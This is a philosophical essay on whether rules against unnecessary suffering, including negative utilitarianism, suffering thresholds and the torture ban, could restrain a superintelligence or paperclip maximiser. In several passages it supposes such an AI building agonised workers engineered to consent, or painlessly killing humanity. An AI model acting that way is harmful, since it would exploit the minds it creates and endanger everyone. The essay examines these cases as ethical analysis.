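Mawson thinks compensation can sometimes help justify suffering. He imagines parents whose son will die without a bone marrow donation, which only a baby brother or sister can provide. They have a second child partly for this reason and put her through a painful operation when she is too young to understand it. They love her for her own sake and give her a very good life, which she would have had even without the operation. Later they explain what they did, and she approves. Mawson thinks the parents acted permissibly, although the operation didn't benefit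 her and she couldn't consent to it.

Maitzen imagines someone who clones a child, treats it splendidly until the last minute of its life, then lets another person abuse it to death so that onlookers will be too revolted ever to abuse a child. Mawson agrees that this is wrong. He would allow such exploitation only if the exploiter intended to compensate the victim, and knew that the victim would later be compensated and would then endorse what had happened.

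A superintelligence could meet these conditions more reliably than any parent. It could provide almost any compensation, and if it designed the victims, it could make sure they approved afterwards. It could also get around Stump's safeguard by building minds that can't feel joy until they have suffered agony. Their suffering would then be necessary for their own benefit, but only because the agent chose to make them that way.

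### Minds designed to consent

It is doubtful that approving of suffering afterwards counts as consenting to it. Maitzen compares people who feel no resentment in heaven with abuse victims who, as adults, take drugs that make them uninterested in complaining. Their indifference doesn't make the abuse acceptable. Mawson argues that if later consent made suffering voluntary, we could not know that any suffering was involuntary until the end of time, since the victim might still consent. He thinks suffering is involuntary if it was against the person's will when it happened.

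Tacit consent is also easy to apply too broadly. Draper reports that Stump compares Christians with soldiers, who don't want to suffer but have agreed to risk it for a cause. He wonders what she would say about people with genuine faith who never understood that it involved suffering.

It would be safer to require consent in advance, from someone who understands what will happen and can refuse. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they don't think this would reliably protect even AIs as clever as adult humans. A designer could build an AI to consent. Or, since employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant AI could copy itself until there was an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed.

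A designed worker might not suffer at all. Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds that never complain about their servitude and truly enjoy it. Making them might be wrong, but the principle against unnecessary suffering wouldn't cover it, because they wouldn't be suffering. The problem case for the sufferer-centred condition is a worker who is in agony and has been built to agree to it.

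The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that both kinds of design can be wrong. They discuss the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which was bred to want to be eaten and recommends its own shoulder to the diners. If an AI deserves as much moral consideration as a human, they think, its makers should give it enough self-respect to see that its interests matter as much as theirs, and should leave it free to reflect on the values they gave it and to reject them.

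This explains what is wrong with the cow's consent without implying that designed preferences never count. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, and human parents try to shape their children's motives too. But a worker who might reconsider is less useful to a maximiser than one who can't, so the maximiser has a reason to create workers who are unable to reconsider.

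Bostrom and Shulman also suggest avoiding the creation of a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. Under this rule, the sufferer's approval can't justify a miserable life. The rule doesn't address a worker whose life is good overall but who is designed to accept a great deal of pain.

### Would an alien accept the condition?

The sufferer-centred condition is much stricter than the original principle. A maximiser would have to give up as much under it as under the restriction to gains in welfare. Even humans disagree about the condition. Classical utilitarians reject it, and most people make exceptions for quarantine and conscription. Jordan and Mawson reject theodical individualism even for God.

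An alien that thought it wrong to use others merely as means would have a good reason to adopt the condition, but it would already share a large part of Kant's ethics. An alien that feared a stronger agent would use it in this way might also have a good reason, but it could get what it wanted from a treaty that protected only its signatories.

Some aliens might accept this condition but apply it differently, because it assumes that we know where one sufferer ends and another begins. A runner may put up with sore legs because she is also the one who gets the medal. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copies of an AI could be more closely related than the distant stages of one human life, and might share rights and responsibilities. An agent made of a million copies could regard one copy's agony as its own suffering, compensated by what the other copies gain, much as a person regards the pain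 of surgery. The copy in agony might disagree if the agent had not designed it to accept this view.

Humans may care about the separate individual partly because of how their history went. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had started in China. It also observes that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens and minds designed never to complain can't do this.

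## Allowing only worse suffering to justify suffering, or banning it outright

The sufferer-centred condition depends on knowing who the sufferer is, which is hard to determine for an agent made of a million copies. Two other rules avoid that question and keep the agent's other goals from affecting what counts as necessary. One allows an agent to cause suffering only to prevent more or worse suffering. The other drops the word "unnecessary" and bans some kinds of suffering whatever they achieve.

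### Only to prevent more suffering

Karl Popper wanted utilitarians to aim for the "least amount of avoidable suffering for all" rather than the greatest happiness (quoted in R. N. Smart, *Negative Utilitarianism*, 1958). In the strictest form of this view, as Knutsson and Vinding define it, an act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to less total suffering.

Doing nothing is then the only right choice among the four factory plans, assuming the output doesn't relieve suffering elsewhere. Neither paperclips nor happy lives can justify even the 10 units of suffering in plan B. The utilitarian superintelligence is not allowed to build its suffering robots, and no agent is allowed to torment simulated people out of curiosity.

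An agent could adopt this idea as a goal or only as a limit. If its goal is to minimise suffering, it has to stop making paperclips and use all its resources to prevent suffering, wherever it occurs. If it just accepts a limit, it may cause suffering only to prevent worse suffering, but it can keep making paperclips in any way that hurts nobody.

Even a goal that allows suffering only to prevent worse suffering permits some torture. Suppose an agent with this goal could deter a thousand torturers only by publicly torturing one of them, because even a convincing fake would fail. It would then be right to do so. Blackmailers could also make such an agent torture on their behalf by threatening to cause worse suffering.

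Painful simulations become permissible again if the research is meant to reduce suffering. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, imagines a future population of 10^32, of whom 99.999999 per cent are extremely happy and the rest, 10^24 people, live in extreme suffering. Suppose an agent thought that an experiment had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing all those miserable lives, an estimate nobody could easily check. It could then create almost a trillion equally miserable lives to run the experiment and still expect to reduce suffering overall.

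### Suffering that no good can outweigh

Strict negative utilitarianism gives small pains the same priority over happiness as large ones. Knutsson and Vinding quote Thomas Hurka, who calls it absurd that, on this view, creating nothing would be better than creating a world of billions of ecstatically happy people in which one person has a brief toothache. A threshold version avoids this objection by giving absolute priority only to extreme suffering.

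Vinding sets the threshold by the sufferer's own judgment. Suffering is beyond it if the person finds the suffering unbearable, so that they couldn't consent to it even if they tried their hardest, and thinks that no good could outweigh it. One of his examples is Dax Cowart, a pilot who was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him for fourteen months against his will. He later became a lawyer, married and described his life as happy, but he still thought that no happiness could make up for what he had gone through.

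Not everyone would agree with Cowart. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) asks readers to choose between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of perfect bliss. It accepts that some people would choose the torture, but questions whether they could make the same choice for others. Its example is a computer that can produce experiences on demand. Walking over hot sand is worth it to someone who then gets to swim. It is much less clear that anyone should use a tenth of the computer to create moments of burning feet and the rest to create moments of swimming, with no memory connecting the two. The utilitarian superintelligence faces a similar choice, but with much worse pain.

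Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a threshold follows from claims that many people would accept. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. A single tortured life must then also be worse than any number of these mildly bad lives. If it were no worse than a million of them, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion million of them.
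3. However many excellent lives we add to the world, the result is worse overall if we also add enough mildly bad lives.
4. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives, so no number of excellent lives can make up for it.

The argument assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that the value of adding lives doesn't depend on who else exists. Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion. A classical utilitarian can accept step 3 but has to reject step 1, because enough mildly bad lives contain more total suffering than ten billion tortured ones. The utilitarian superintelligence is therefore consistent, although many people find it very hard to believe that step 1 is false.

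The threshold protects workers from agony, but the agent's other goals can still justify suffering below it. A maximiser could keep its workers in constant discomfort just short of the threshold, or try to design minds that never judge their own suffering unbearable. Vinding partly answers the second problem by saying that we should judge the suffering of animals, who can't make such evaluations, by how intense it feels. The same approach could apply to minds that a designer has prevented from objecting.

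Vinding also accepts that a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any amount of endurable suffering. He says this hardly matters in practice because intense pain fluctuates, and anyone who endures it for long will almost certainly find it unbearable at some point. That is a reasonable claim about people, but an engineer might be able to build a mind whose pain stays at the same endurable level for a thousand years. Vinding's principle would permit those thousand years of pain to spare someone else a moment of agony.

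### Smart's weapon

Smart objected to Popper's proposal by imagining a ruler who has a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Some people are certain to suffer if humanity goes on living, so a ruler who wanted only to minimise suffering would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought using it would be plainly wicked. He added that, by the same reasoning, even a slightly painful murder would usually benefit the victim, since most people can expect more toothache and illness than "the brief misery of the stiletto".

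Popper also had principles against tyranny and for tolerating the tolerant, which might forbid the ruler to act. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, which it could not do if everyone were dead.

Knutsson (2017) argues that traditional utilitarians cannot fairly make this objection, because their theory would require killing everyone, even in a paradise without suffering, if the victims could be replaced with slightly happier beings. He thinks killing to prevent something terrible is easier to defend than killing to create extra happiness. This is a good reply to anyone choosing between the two theories, but it doesn't make negative utilitarianism safer. It also suggests another danger in the utilitarian superintelligence, which might use us as raw material for happier minds.

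Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would minimise suffering. If only humans died, more wild animals might suffer in their place, and even if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. People who want to reduce suffering also have strong reasons to cooperate with others, nearly all of whom want to live. These reasons are weaker for a superintelligence, which might be able to sterilise the planet permanently and might not need anyone's cooperation. Knutsson allows that, on either theory, using an artificial intelligence to kill everyone could one day be an agent's best option, if the agent were confident enough in it.

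Other replies change the theory. In *Exit duty generator*, Häyry wants to reduce the frustration of two needs, not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. When helping some would frustrate the needs of others, he postpones the verdict pending a fuller ethical analysis. This prevents an automatic duty to kill everyone, but agents with different ends would probably disagree about the fuller analysis. According to Knutsson and Vinding, the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson holds that it is wrong to benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else must die or suffer unbearably for it. That rule would stop an agent from killing us to make room for happier beings, but it doesn't clearly stop Smart's ruler, who kills to prevent suffering.

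Mogensen thinks the threshold view is less vulnerable than the strict one. It ranks outcomes but sets no rules for how to act, so someone who holds it can still believe that killing is wrong. The threshold could also be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever live a life that bad. But a more extreme threshold protects fewer workers. Vinding accepts that, on his principle, it would have been better if the world had never existed, and he blames the world for this. He also insists that reducing suffering requires a commitment to non-violence.

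An agent that treats the prevention of suffering only as a limit on its actions has no duty to use Smart's weapon, but it may do so because a painless weapon causes no suffering. The original principle against unnecessary suffering also permits using the weapon. A paperclip maximiser could satisfy both rules by painlessly killing everyone before it started work.

### Dropping the word "unnecessary"

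In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar. Some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks their reaction more likely shows that they believe it is wrong to use a child like this, however much happiness results, than that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering like hers. He no longer shares their reaction if the child lives in a distant country and the city is not using her but would have to sacrifice its happiness to rescue her.

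If he is right, people who sympathise with those who leave Omelas may want a ban on certain acts rather than a ranking of outcomes. A ban on causing any suffering would make it wrong to pull out a tooth or end a love affair, so nobody could sensibly adopt one. The best-known absolute ban is on torture.

Article 2(2) of the UN Convention against Torture, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984, bars governments from justifying torture by exceptional circumstances of any kind, including war, the threat of war, political instability and other public emergencies. Under the Convention, a government can't defend torture even by showing that it was the only way to save the country.

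In 1999 the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on methods that the country's security service used to interrogate suspected terrorists, such as violent shaking and tying them up in painful positions. The government relied on the defence of necessity in Israeli criminal law, but the Court held that this defence could not authorise such methods, because it excuses an individual's response to an emergency and can't be the basis of a general policy. The Court was prepared to accept, though, that an interrogator who used force to find a ticking bomb might plead necessity if he were later prosecuted. It also said that if interrogators put sacks over suspects' heads to stop them from recognising each other, there were less harmful ways to do that.

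The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in Gäfgen v Germany (2010). In 2002 Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt, and the police who arrested him hoped the boy was still alive. On the orders of the deputy police chief, an officer threatened Gäfgen with severe pain unless he said where the boy was. Gäfgen told them, but he had already killed the boy. The Court classed the threat as inhuman treatment, not torture, and held that the ban on both applies even when someone's life is at risk. German judges had convicted the two policemen but given them only suspended fines, which the Court considered far too lenient.

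Israeli law could still excuse an interrogator after the event on grounds of necessity, and the German judges made allowances for the policemen's motives when sentencing them. Even under an absolute ban, it seems difficult to punish someone severely for trying to save a child.

### What counts as torture

Article 1 of the Convention defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally, with some involvement by an official. It must be inflicted for a purpose such as obtaining information, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for a reason based on discrimination. The definition excludes pain or suffering that arises only from lawful sanctions, or that is inherent in or incidental to them.

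Under the principle against unnecessary suffering, an agent's purpose can excuse the suffering it causes. In the Convention, by contrast, a purpose such as extracting a confession helps to make the act torture, and no purpose can then justify the act, however strongly the agent holds it.

An agent might escape the definition of torture in other ways. The suffering has to be severe, and people can disagree about when it is. The definition excludes suffering that is merely a side effect, so it wouldn't cover worker programs that happened to be miserable. Using pain to force workers to work faster would look much more like coercion, but the agent might not be a public official. If it also wrote the laws, it could describe the pain as a lawful penalty for slow work. Many lawyers would answer that a sanction must also be lawful under international law, since otherwise any state could legalise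 torture by passing a statute.

The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't define torture, but the judges who apply it face a similar problem with punishment. They ask whether the suffering goes beyond what is inevitable in a legitimate form of treatment or punishment. "Inevitable" means much the same as "necessary" here, and someone still has to decide which punishments are legitimate.

Banning torture therefore moves part of the problem into the definition of torture, but it also makes the problem smaller, because an act that counts as torture is forbidden whatever its purpose. A ban covering every agent and every being that can suffer would forbid torturing one person to deter a thousand torturers, even though negative utilitarianism requires it. It would also forbid deliberately tormenting simulated people to learn how to reduce suffering. It would have to cover unintended suffering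 as well to protect workers whose agony is only a side effect.

### How much risk is too much?

Almost anything an agent does has some chance of causing severe suffering by accident. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute rules have trouble with such chances. A rule that forbids any chance of the harm forbids almost every act, while one that applies only when the harm is certain forbids almost nothing, because almost nothing is certain.

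One could instead limit the acceptable risk. Suppose an agent may never take a risk of more than one in a million of causing agony, but may take smaller risks if the benefit is large enough. It wants to build three million workers, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of ending up in agony. The rule permits building any one of them. But building them all carries about a 78 per cent chance that at least one will be in agony, so the rule forbids a series of acts that it permits individually, which in Huemer's terms means that two rights can make a wrong.

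The agent could apply the limit to its whole plan, but a large enough civilisation would then exceed it through ordinary life alone. Huemer makes a similar point about criminal trials. Courts that require absolute certainty can never convict anyone, but with any lower standard they will eventually punish innocent people, which an absolutist may believe is always wrong.

Giving severe suffering infinite weight doesn't help either. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that each cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient. The risk of death is 20 per cent for the first drug, 1 per cent for the second and one in a hundred million for the third. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death is infinitely bad, so is any chance of one, and all three drugs are equally bad.

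Smith suggests ignoring some risks altogether, choosing which ones by how abnormal the harm would be rather than how improbable. This might suit a hospital, where people know what normally happens. It would be harder to apply to a new kind of mind, because nobody would know yet what was normal for it.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer the objection with ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Smith explains how finite numbers could make this work. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter, and so on, any number of headaches adds up to less than 2, so a death that counts as 2 is worse than all of them.

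Suppose all the paperclips an agent could ever make are worth less than 2 units of value in total, and one case of torture counts as a loss of 2,000,000 units. No number of paperclips could justify a risk of torture of one in a million or more, but smaller risks might be acceptable. The agent would also avoid Huemer's paradox, because each further batch of paperclips would be worth less and eventually wouldn't justify its share of the risk.

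Smith objects that this method, when applied to headaches, values some people's well-being more than others'. Paperclips have no well-being, so the objection doesn't apply to them. But a maximiser that values each additional paperclip equally would have to change its goal to use the method. The figure of 2,000,000 is also a finite weight on suffering, and a different figure would make a different risk acceptable. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves formal results about which theories with absolute constraints can handle uncertainty. Even if such a theory can handle it, agents would still need to agree on how much risk to allow.

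Huemer doubts that a ban on intentional torture avoids this difficulty, even though an agent can usually know what it intends. If it is always wrong to harm an innocent person intentionally but sometimes right to harm a guilty one, a person who isn't sure whether someone is innocent still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Similarly, an agent might intentionally send a pain signal to a worker without knowing whether the worker can feel anything.

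### Giving up a method

Smart conceded that a principle about suffering has one political advantage, because people agree more readily on evils than on goods. Strict negative utilitarianism loses this advantage because, as a goal, it suits only agents that already care about nothing but reducing suffering. Even as a limit on how agents pursue other goals, it would require a paperclip maximiser to give up any number of paperclips to avoid causing one more toothache than it prevented.

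The threshold version is easier to accept, because it permits the toothache. Its defenders can also appeal to the experience of agony, as Pearce did. BLTC Research claims that some suffering can "quite literally compel assent" to negative utilitarianism. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that someone might judge a week of torture unacceptable while enduring it, worthwhile after years of bliss, and unacceptable again if the torture resumed. So someone who has experienced both might not settle on an answer.

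The ban on torture has the best record of winning agreement. More than 170 states have joined the UN Convention against Torture, including states with very different religions and political systems. Many of them still torture people, but they could agree to the text because it prohibits a method and leaves them mostly free to want what they like. For the same reason, the ban could suit agents with alien goals. An agent with no use for torture could accept it without sacrificing anything, but the ban wouldn't change its behavior. An agent whose goals depended on torture would have to accept a worse result, perhaps a much worse one, and its goals would give it no reason to.
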